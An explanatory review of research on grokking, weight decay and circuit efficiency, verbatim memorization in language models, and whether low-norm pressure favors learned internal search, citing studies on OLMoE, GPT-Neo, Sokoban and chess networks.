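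To find the mechanism, the researchers replaced one internal state at a time with the state from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. In the grokked model, the lower layers retrieve the first fact, which gives the intermediate entity (Michelle, in the example), and the upper layers then retrieve the second. The model already represented the intermediate entity when grokking began, but this had little influence on the answer. That influence grew during grokking, so the model was gradually forming the second step. Before that, it had probably linked each question directly to its answer.

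Wang and colleagues explain the switch from memorizing to generalizing by circuit efficiency, but they count stored facts, whereas Varma and colleagues measured norms. With nine conclusions per stated fact, the memorizing circuit has to store ten items for each stated fact. The generalizing circuit stores each stated fact once in the lower layers and at most once more in the upper layers. The count is a reasonable stand-in for norm, but an item need not take up the same norm in both circuits. The effect of weight decay on the delay is also ambiguous, because stronger decay may have acted partly by raising the effective learning rate.

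The model failed a stricter test on 5 percent of the stated facts, which the researchers had included in training only on their own, never as part of a conclusion. After 2 million steps, or about 20 timescales, the model still couldn't chain these facts together. Its upper layers held no copy of them because no training example required one. Adding the copies would raise the norm without lowering the training loss, so weight decay would, if anything, discourage the more general solution. When the upper four layers shared their weights with the lower four, one copy could serve both steps, and the model slowly learned to chain these facts.

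On a second task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age, the ordinary transformer also generalized to the set-aside facts. It retrieved both values in parallel in the same lower layers, so it needed to store each fact only once. How far efficiency pressure led to generalization therefore depended on what the architecture allowed the model to reuse.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines what these circuits do and whether they transfer. *Grokking in the wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) applies data augmentation to real-world multi-step reasoning. Augmentation is a natural way to raise the ratio of inferred to stated facts. Ordinary text is unlikely to state seven or more conclusions for every fact it contains, so without augmentation, models may rarely train under the conditions of the synthetic experiments.

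### In-context learning that fades

A model can also move in the opposite direction during training, from a general method to a memorized one. In in-context learning, a model uses examples in its input to answer a question, without changing its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. The eight always included images of the same character as the ninth, so a model could copy the matching label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept its label throughout training, so a model could instead memorize the labels in its weights. Giving the characters new labels in test inputs revealed which method a model used.

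The matching method appeared first and then slowly faded over runs of up to 50 million steps, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the method reached its peak. L2 regularization slowed the fading and, at the right strength, prevented it throughout training. Penalties above 0.0001 were too strong, and the fading returned.

Singh and colleagues infer that the matching circuit has the smaller norm. If they are right, an explicit norm penalty can preserve a general algorithm that a transformer would otherwise lose. Implicit bias alone would then look less reliable, because unregularized training with Adam moved toward the solution with the larger norm. But they base the inference on the penalty's effect rather than on a comparison of the two circuits' norms. The two circuits also may not fit the data equally well. Attention always puts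 a little weight on the wrong examples, and they suggest that cross-entropy therefore keeps favoring memorized labels.

The effect of weight decay also depends on which weights it shrinks. In the same experiments, decay on the attention layers alone did not stop in-context learning from fading, while decay on the MLP layers or the image encoder reduced the fading. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found that in-context learning faded in a one-layer transformer when they regularized the attention weights more heavily than the MLP. Weight decay apparently weakens whichever mechanism relies more on the weights it shrinks, whether or not that mechanism is the general one.

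Nguyen and Reddy also offer a different explanation for a critical dataset size. Their network memorized when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 labeled items and learned in context when it had far more. They show that this threshold depends on the speed of memorization, not on the network running out of storage. Larger datasets take longer to memorize, which gives the in-context mechanism more time to form. Weight decay can't have produced the threshold, because their default value of 10^(−10) at a learning rate of 0.01 gives a timescale of a trillion steps. They add that capacity could be the limiting factor in other architectures.

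The two methods can also share parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. It gave way to a hybrid strategy, in which the model used memorized associations to pick the right label but needed that label to appear in its input. During the switch, the second layer hardly changed, while the first layer's attention heads went from attending to the previous position to attending to the current one. In-context learning could emerge quickly only because the second layer was forming at the same time as part of the slower strategy. The simple efficiency model gives each circuit its own norm, which is hard to do when two circuits share a layer.

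*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports the same fading in another synthetic task, but none of these experiments used a large language model. In the 2023 experiments, the fading came later when there were more classes or when class frequencies were moderately skewed. Natural language has both properties, and Singh and colleagues suggest this may be why nobody had documented the effect in language models.

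### The search for grokking in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Its layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only some of them. The researchers used ten evenly spaced checkpoints from its pretraining, which was close to a single pass through the data.

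They count a training passage as memorized once its loss falls below a small threshold and stays near its final value. They measure generalization as accuracy on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and a specialized field, after lightly fine-tuning each checkpoint to follow instructions.

In single-pass training, a low loss on a passage doesn't show that the model has memorized it in the sense of the original grokking experiments, because a model can predict an easy passage well without seeing it first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage may converge before the model trains on it, and that earlier work might have called this generalization. A better test of memorization would compare the loss on passages the model has seen with the loss on similar passages it hasn't.

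They found no grokking in the data as a whole, because the model learned different passages at different times. They then looked for "local" grokking. They grouped passages by the checkpoint at which the loss settled, and benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, then paired groups with similar content. In the four pairs they plot for mathematics, accuracy jumped well after the loss had settled, and the delay was longer for passages whose loss settled later.

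The grouping itself can produce such jumps. If the seventh checkpoint is the earliest from which the model always answers a question correctly, the model must have answered it wrongly at the sixth. A group of such questions therefore goes from 0 to 100 percent accuracy at the seventh checkpoint, whatever happened inside the model. Suppose a model learns 100 of 1,000 questions at each of ten checkpoints, so that its total accuracy rises in a straight line. If the loss on the passages most similar to the seventh group settled at the third checkpoint, the group shows a sudden jump after a delay of four checkpoints. The model in this example only learns different skills at different times, without replacing a memorized table with a rule. Li and colleagues also focused on passages whose loss settled early, which leaves more room for a delay.

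Their evidence from inside the model doesn't depend on grouping the questions. After the loss on a set of passages had settled, the model routed different passages through increasingly similar sequences of experts. Benchmark accuracy rose as the sequences became more similar, with absolute correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 across the four domains. This suggests growing reuse, although routing in the final layer became more varied. The correlations use at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, even if neither affects the other.

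### Exposed and unexposed grammar

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize the OLMoE study because its fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the dynamics come from pretraining alone, and because a definition based on training loss has no held-out set for comparison. In place of the missing split, they divide pairs of sentences into exposed and unexposed. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, as in "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A pair counts as exposed if the critical phrase from either sentence ("this sketch" or "this sketches") appears word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

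The models had 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and were trained for 2,000 steps on web text. For five types of grammar, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80 percent accuracy on exposed sentence pairs 100 to 900 steps before it did on unexposed pairs. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce these lags. The model's preference for the correct sentence, measured on a continuous scale, mostly rose over the same period, so the 80 percent threshold alone did not create the transition.

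The researchers selected these five types from the benchmark's 67 sets of sentence pairs. They first removed sets that the model learned too early or too late to show a transition, and sets that they couldn't split suitably. Of the six that remained, they kept the five with a significant lag in at least two training runs. The sixth had no lag. The results therefore show that such lags exist, but not how common they are.

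Word frequency may also explain the lags more simply than memorization does. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model could learn the grammar of common words first without memorizing any phrase. Random splits control for the size of the groups but not for word frequency. A phrase also counts as exposed if it appears anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if the model had already learned to handle it before it appeared. Muckatira and colleagues caution that an unexposed phrase may follow a rule the model has seen in many other sentences.

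Their measurements of complexity don't clearly show that the model became simpler. The number of bits needed to encode unexposed phrases fell mostly during the lag, but this is the model's loss on those phrases, not the description length of the model. The differences between the model's internal states for paired correct and incorrect sentences had a higher effective rank after generalization, so its representation of grammar had spread over more directions.

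Weight decay is unlikely to have caused these lags. At the 60-million-parameter model's learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 has a timescale of 10,000 steps, five times the length of the run. The grammar lags also occurred early in training, while the overall loss was still falling, unlike the delay in modular addition. They probably reflect the order in which the model learned things.

### Evidence on weight norm at scale

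Other studies of language models have found internal changes before a visible improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one in which attention patterns for syntax formed before scores on a grammar benchmark rose, and another in which circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had plateaued. Li and colleagues cite work on a 162-million-parameter model that learned to copy text in a grokking-like way. These cases resemble the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues measured in modular addition. But a mechanism can form before performance visibly improves without replacing a memorized table or being under any pressure from the weight norm.

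The evidence that links norm to generalization gets weaker as models get larger. In small arithmetic networks, researchers have changed the delay before generalization by setting the norm directly. In the experiments on two-step reasoning and in-context learning, they varied the regularization and inferred which circuit had the smaller norm. For OLMoE and the grammar tests, they compared checkpoints, which can't separate the effect of the norm from everything else that changes during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining, where the dataset size, weight decay and number of passes through the data are different.

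The closest evidence at the billion-parameter scale is still Han and colleagues' finding that stronger decay came with a smaller loss gap, but differences in effective learning rate could also explain that result. A more direct test would train the same language model with several strengths of weight decay, match the effective learning rates, and repeat some of the text many times. If pressure toward low norm selects general mechanisms at this scale, stronger decay should shorten the lag between learning the repeated passages and predicting similar unseen ones. The circuits that take over should also produce larger logits relative to their norm than the circuits they replace.

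## What does the growth of verbatim memorization with model size show?

Larger language models can reproduce more of their training text word for word. If training strongly favored reusable algorithms over stored examples even when parameters are plentiful, adding parameters should not lead a model to store more text. Since it does, either the preference is weak or storing the text helps enough to outweigh it. The evidence rules out a pressure strong enough to keep specific details out of the weights, but it is compatible with a weaker pressure toward general mechanisms.

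### Model size, repetition and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured verbatim memorization, in which a model stores a training passage well enough to reproduce it word for word. They gave a model the beginning of a training passage and generated a continuation by always choosing the most probable next token. They counted the passage as extractable if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, matched the original exactly.

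"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. The main sample contained far more repeated text than the Pile does, so only the comparisons between models are informative. The share of passages that a model completed verbatim rose by 19 percentage points with a tenfold increase in parameters. It also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appears in the training data. Longer prompts raised it too, from 33 percent with 50 tokens to 65 percent with 450 tokens in the largest model.

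Better guessing by larger models can't explain most of the growth in memorization with model size. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. GPT-2's rate also didn't grow with model size.

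In a random sample of the Pile, the trend was much weaker. With long prompts, the smallest GPT-Neo model completed 4 percent of passages, the largest GPT-Neo model 7 percent, and the largest GPT-2 model 2 percent. If we treat GPT-2's 2 percent as guesses and subtract it from both GPT-Neo figures, the largest GPT-Neo model memorized only about 2.5 times as many passages as the smallest, with 48 times as many parameters.

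The training data can matter more than size. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated collection that overlaps with the Pile. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to careful curation or to other differences in the data. In a clearer comparison, between models with 1.5 billion parameters, removing exact duplicates lowered the memorized share from 3.6 to 1.2 percent for passages that originally occurred fewer than 35 times.

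### Faster memorization, less forgetting

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tracked memorization during training in models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first given the preceding text. Larger models needed fewer passes through a 103-million-token dataset to memorize 90 percent of it, even at the same learning rate. They also generally memorized more before their validation loss began to rise, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the difference.

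To measure forgetting, the researchers trained a model once on a batch of held-out text and then resumed ordinary training. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly and then leveled off, at a higher value in larger models. Part of this difference probably reflects generalization, since larger models predict more tokens correctly in text they have never seen. But repeating the batch several times raised the final accuracy by roughly a percentage point in the smallest model, so some of that accuracy came from memory.

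Tirumala and colleagues set weight decay and dropout to zero. Their results therefore show that Adam's implicit bias does not prevent memorization, but they don't measure how much an explicit penalty would reduce it.

The effect of size also appears in newer models. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained under the same conditions. The smaller model memorized less text and did worse on other tasks. Its exact matches were too rare for a stable comparison, so the paper uses a score for partial overlap. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds that Llama 2 70B can reproduce many more passages almost exactly than the smaller Llama 2 models can. A larger model sometimes reproduces exactly a passage that a smaller model reproduces with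 a few errors, so memorization seems to be a matter of degree.

### Whole books

Average rates can hide extensive memorization of particular works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They took a 50-token excerpt every ten characters through each book and calculated the probability that a model would continue it with exactly the next 50 tokens. The table shows how much of two books was covered by continuations that reached a given probability.

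| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | At least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. When given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B also generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. But the model had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages from Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 books that the researchers sampled.

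Smaller models generally memorized less, but models of similar size differed widely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 percent for DeepSeek's 67B model and 6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models also memorized more of some books than older Llama models of similar size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to training choices. Popular books are also likely to appear elsewhere in the training data as excerpts and copies, which would explain why a model memorizes one novel and not another.

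Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, also found memorized books in commercial models. In August and September 2025, they recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Most of their runs on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. These figures don't reliably rank the models, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. They also can't show an effect of size, because the developers have not published parameter counts.

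Shorter matches need a control like the one Carlini and colleagues used. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. The model reproduced 7.54 percent of short passages from its training data and 1.84 percent of similar passages that were not in it, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction.

### Capacity in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization in bits, which lets them separate it from generalization. They compare a trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the kind of data in question. The unintended memorization of a passage x is the number of bits the trained model saves beyond the reference:

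U(x) = log₂ max{p(x), p_ref(x)} − log₂ p_ref(x)

Here p(x) and p_ref(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to the passage. If the reference gives it a probability of 2^(−100) and the trained model gives it 2^(−60), the trained model has memorized 40 bits about it. If both models give a correct sum a high probability, almost none of it counts as memorized.

To measure capacity, they trained GPT-2-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings, which made generalization impossible. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string 704. The models memorized small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total number of memorized bits stopped rising at a limit nearly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million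 bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the extra bits therefore did not store data. These estimates are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. As the dataset grew, unintended memorization first rose and then fell. Test loss got worse as the information in the data approached the model's capacity, and improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalize. On the largest datasets, the models reproduced training passages about as often as passages that were not in the training data.

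They describe this shift as grokking, but they compare models trained on different amounts of data instead of following a single training run.

### Scarcity or regularization

This result supports parameter scarcity as the source of the shift. While they had spare capacity, the models memorized details of individual training examples. They began to generalize at a dataset size that depended on their number of parameters, as expected if they had run out of capacity. In the circuit-efficiency theory, the critical dataset size does not depend directly on the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues trained with Adam and mention no weight decay, so an explicit norm penalty probably did not cause the shift.

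Results on random strings can't distinguish between the two explanations. Regularization pressure favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, but a random string has no general solution to favor over storing it. A model under strong regularization pressure might therefore still fill its capacity with random strings. The text experiment is more relevant because text contains patterns that a model can reuse.

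Two features of that experiment weaken its support for scarcity. Test loss heavily penalizes confident errors, so a model that has memorized a small dataset can have a high test loss even if it has learned some general patterns. Measured memorization also depends on the reference model. When the reference was a larger model trained on more data, it often predicted passages better than the small model. The formula then gives zero memorization, even if the small model has stored something about the passage.

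Small arithmetic networks also show that a network can generalize even when memorizing its training answers would take only a small part of its capacity. The division network that Power and colleagues trained has 400,000 parameters and could hold roughly 1.4 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Its training answers take at most 33,000 bits, about 2 percent of that capacity, yet it eventually generalized. The 3.6-bit estimate comes from a different task, but it would have to be far too high for a shortage of capacity to explain why this network generalized.

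Scarcity of capacity is a more plausible explanation for large language models because they train on so much text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the size of the text. Even well compressed, the text would contain far more information than the model could store. Limited capacity can therefore favor reuse in pretraining even without weight decay.

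Scarcity also predicts that larger models memorize more, because they have room for passages that a smaller model could store only by displacing something more useful. But the trend is also compatible with pressure from weight decay, if a larger model can store a passage with a smaller increase in weight norm.

### When memorizing is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how much repetition makes a passage worth storing under an L2 penalty. Suppose a passage of ℓ tokens occurs r times in a training set of D tokens, and that storing it lowers the loss on each of those tokens by s. The average loss then falls by rℓs/D. If the stored copy adds Δ to the squared norm, the penalty rises by λ′Δ/2, so storing the passage lowers the total objective if

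r > λ′DΔ/(2ℓs)

The threshold is lower for text that is hard to predict, because storing it reduces the loss more per token. It is also lower if the model can store the passage with little norm. Larger models may be able to do this, given the falling norms that Belkin and colleagues measured, so they could memorize more even at the same penalty strength. For AdamW, the formula is only a rough guide.

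The results on repetition fit this calculation. Models store widely repeated passages far more often than rare ones, and removing duplicates reduces memorization. Carlini and colleagues found that open source licenses and code were among the passages that models of every size had memorized. An exact copy predicts such passages much better than general knowledge of English or programming does.

Rare text can also be worth storing. In a 20-million-parameter model trained past its capacity on mostly English text, Morris and colleagues found that the passages with the rarest words were usually the most memorized. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in other languages, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single token. Repetition can't explain this, because the dataset had no duplicates. The model had seen too little Japanese to predict the passage from general patterns,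 so it gained a lot by storing it.

Many facts have no shorter description than the facts themselves. No rule derives a person's phone number from their name, so a model must store the number to answer correctly. Tirumala and colleagues found that models memorized nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives, perhaps because nouns and numbers identify a particular passage. Morris and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Brown and colleagues (2021) on tasks that require memorization for high accuracy. Pressure toward short descriptions would still leave such facts in the weights.

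Stored passages can also coexist with general mechanisms. When the smaller GPT-Neo models failed to reproduce a passage, they usually continued it with the right theme and syntax but the wrong content. The largest model apparently added the specific wording to a general ability that the smaller ones already had. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that the lower layers of Pythia models were the most involved in memorizing and forgetting, and that changing a small set of influential parameters could remove memorization from the final model. This suggests that stored passages depend on a limited part of the network, which would leave room for general circuits elsewhere.

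The small share of training text that is memorized is weaker evidence for compression pressure than it seems, because it could still take up a substantial share of the model's capacity. Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 1 percent of the Pile is extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model. That is about 8 gigabytes of text, while the model's capacity is only 2.7 gigabytes at the estimated 3.6 bits per parameter. The text fits because much of it is repeated or easy to predict.

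Memorizing a single famous book takes up very little of a large model's capacity. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters. If storing it takes one bit per character, it would fill about a millionth of the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model. The memorization of whole books is therefore weak evidence about whether the model is under pressure to save capacity elsewhere.

### Direct tests of weight decay

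Few experiments have varied weight decay and measured verbatim memorization. An early one, in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), inserted secrets, called canaries, into the training data of a language model with about 600,000 parameters. The model did not overfit its 5-megabyte dataset, and weight decay did not reduce memorization. When trained on only 5 percent of the data, the model did overfit, but weight decay still had no effect on how exposed the secret was. This is evidence against a strong effect, but the model was tiny by current standards, and a secret is a particularly hard case because no general rule can replace it.

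*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that weight decay and the learning-rate schedule contribute to language models forgetting earlier training examples, as past updates fade from the weights. This effect concerns examples that stop appearing, so it is compatible with weight decay failing to remove text that keeps recurring. Tirumala and colleagues also saw forgetting without weight decay, so later updates must erase some memorized examples on their own.

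More recently, Han and colleagues measured overfitting rather than word-for-word recall. Models trained with stronger weight decay had a smaller gap between their loss on training text and on unseen text, which means they gained less from having seen the training text. Han and colleagues connect this to a known trade-off in which models that learn new information more easily also tend to forget more. Models with a smaller average gap could still recall the most repeated passages, since those passages contribute little to the average.

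### Separating weak pressure from worthwhile memorization

The threshold formula suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could insert random strings into the training data, repeating some more often than others, and find how many repetitions a model needs to memorize half of the strings. If the norm penalty limits memorization, this number should rise with the strength of weight decay. If limited capacity is the constraint, the number should fall as models grow and depend little on weight decay. The models would also need matching effective learning rates.

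Researchers can use random strings to measure how much of a model's resources storage takes up, but to test whether training removes stored copies that are no longer useful, they need repeated passages that follow a rule the model also learns, such as particular sums with their answers. Once the model can calculate the answers, storing them separately barely lowers the loss. Researchers could then disable the mechanism that does the calculation and check whether the model still correctly answers the sums it saw most often.

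If those copies survive in a model with spare capacity, the pressure against redundant storage is weak. If they disappear while the random strings remain, the model keeps specific details only where they improve its predictions. Comparing models trained with and without weight decay would show whether decay removed the copies. The measure that Morris and colleagues use can't show by itself whether the copies remain, because a correct answer has the same probability whether the model recalls it, calculates it or does both.

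## Would low-norm pressure favor internal search over many heuristics?

Pressure toward a low weight norm would probably favor circuits that serve many inputs, but in a standard transformer it only weakly favors internal search, and it gives hardly any reason to expect one objective over another. The compression argument for mesa-optimizers tends to treat shared circuits, search and a particular objective as a single claim, but they are separate. A heuristic that covers a thousand situations is a shared circuit, but it isn't search because it doesn't compare options, and two networks that run the same search can still have different objectives.

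### One procedure for many situations

The case for search extends the circuit-efficiency argument from answers to policies. A network that has to act well in many situations could store a heuristic for each kind of situation, and each new heuristic would add to its norm. It could instead learn one procedure that proposes actions, predicts their results and picks the best. The norm of that procedure would stay the same however many situations it handled. Like the general rule for modular addition, the procedure should become the more efficient option once the training data are varied enough.

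The post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues against this conclusion, but notes two further arguments for it from the researcher John Wentworth. Some heuristics help with a very wide range of search problems, and large search problems often break down into smaller ones. For example, a route from Paris to Rome may go through Milan, and the same path-finding method can plan both parts. Both points give one set of weights more possible uses.

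### The norm cost of repeated steps

A network without loops can't rerun a stored step as a program can, so each additional iteration of a search needs another copy of the weights in a later layer. A commenter under *Inductive biases stick around* concluded that looping optimization algorithms are not even remotely compressible in such networks. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* uses this to object to the original compression argument, which assumes that an algorithm with a short program is also compact inside a network.

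A simple calculation shows the effect on the norm. Suppose one step of a search needs a squared norm of s and the search takes T steps, while each heuristic needs a squared norm of h. Without loops, the search costs Ts in total, so it has a smaller norm than a collection of H heuristics only if

H > Ts/h

With invented values of s = 50, h = 2 and T = 20, the search has to replace more than 500 heuristics for low-norm pressure to favor it. If the network could run the same weights 20 times, the search would have to replace more than 25. The transformer that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained on two-step reasoning similarly needed a second copy of any fact it used in the second step.

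Each transformer layer does reuse its weights across token positions. A transformer could therefore evaluate many candidates in parallel without increasing its weight norm, if it represented them at different positions. But no evaluation can build on the result of another in the same layer, so refining a plan step by step still takes separate layers.

Training also has to find each copy. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy* argues that gradient descent adjusts each weight as if the others stayed fixed, so it would take a big coincidence for many layers to learn matching steps of one algorithm. A commenter replied that if a single optimization step lowers the loss, training will reinforce it even when no other layer does anything similar. This reply is fairly convincing for a short search in which every added step helps, but less so for a method that helps only after many steps. The post's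 author withdrew the argument because of a study in which transformers learned a variant of gradient descent, but later restored it because the study used a simplified one-layer transformer and very particular problems.

### Short programs can be slow

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* makes a separate objection, which is that the shortest program for a task is often a very slow search. Bogosort, for instance, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Description length doesn't account for running time, but a network can do only a fixed amount of computation per pass (50 serial steps in the post's example). If it uses some of that computation to evaluate options it will reject, it has less left for computing a good action directly. The post therefore predicts that gradient descent will find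 something closer to a bundle of heuristics, except on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes.

The disagreement is partly about the word "search". In the post, it means a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best one. A critic in the comments defined it as any general method for finding good solutions to a broad class of problems, and argued that this is the meaning relevant to mesa-optimization. People solve hard problems mostly with abstractions and analogies, and may directly evaluate only a few dozen options. That counts as search under the critic's definition but hardly under the post's. A network could also use learned heuristics to narrow a short search to a few promising options. The objection about computation is strong against brute-force search but much weaker against this mixture of heuristics and search.

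Neither definition implies that the compressible policy training finds will be search. The commenter under *Inductive biases stick around* suggested that the act of compression, rather than the property of being compressible, may produce an agent. A network might contain only heuristics even if a short search program could describe everything it does in training. In an unfamiliar situation, such a network would extend its heuristics and would have no general method to apply.

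### Planning in a network with loops

Recurrent networks run the same weights many times, so they don't need a separate copy for each step. The best-understood example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network was trained with reinforcement learning and has no built-in planner. It runs its three layers three times before each move, and its internal state carries over to the next move.

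Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes paces in cycles at the start, which gives it extra computation, and training rewards this.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. Of the 96 channels in the network's hidden state, 59 store the plan. High activity at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. The network builds a plan as follows:

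1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small sets of weights extend these pieces square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it.
4. If two paths for a box compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

Stopping the 59 plan channels from carrying information between moves lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen plan channels. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. This is good evidence of a general procedure, since stored responses to small boards would be of little use on a board 16 times as large.

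Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. It doesn't fit either definition of search neatly, because it compares a few partial paths instead of a long series of candidates, and it solves only Sokoban. It does support the claim that planning can develop when a network applies the same weights repeatedly and the puzzles leave few shortcuts. But the researchers studied networks that were already trained, so their results can't show whether a low norm contributed to the planning. The reward for solving levels may have been enough to produce it.

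Language models have a loop too, because they write their reasoning one token at a time and reuse all their weights for each token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can propose, evaluate and reject many plans with one set of weights. The objection about copies therefore doesn't apply to written reasoning, and the limit on serial steps is much looser. However, a long search has to pass through text, because a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only through the written tokens. Training that rewards correct answers also favors such a search directly if it improves the answers, so low-norm pressure may add little.

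### Look-ahead without loops

The policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero is a harder case for planning. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that picks a move in a single pass. The full engine adds an external tree search, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues left it out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. They also fine-tuned the network to use only the current position, without the earlier moves, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains.

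The network treats each square of the board as a token, so the researchers could replace the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. This had an unusually large effect on the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in layer 10 typically lowered the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 13 percent. A probe, which is a small model trained to read information from the activations, predicted the second move with 92 percent accuracy.

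Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads that follow the movement rules of particular pieces: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These 78 heads, out of 360 in the network, are spread fairly evenly over its layers. If they apply the same rules at different stages of the computation, this is the kind of duplication a network without loops would need. However, the heads may have other functions, and nobody has measured how much the duplication adds to the weight norm.

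The result shows that a network can learn a short look-ahead despite the copies, but not that a preference for compact policies produced it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the network is trained to predict how often the engine's tree search visits each move. Imitating a search accurately may require some look-ahead, whatever the effect on the norm.

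Sandmann and colleagues also found that look-ahead does not always determine the move. They read off the move the network would choose after each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. The network solved another 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection criteria. Look-ahead worked much as usual in the failed puzzles, but the late layers shifted toward safer play. Of the failed puzzles, 87.3 percent required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered the network away from safer play, it solved 71.7 percent of them.

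This network therefore contains both look-ahead and heuristics strong enough to override it. The simple efficiency model predicts that one circuit takes over when two give the same outputs on the training data. Here the two mechanisms disagree in some positions, and each probably improves the fit in others, so the model gives no reason to expect a norm penalty to remove either.

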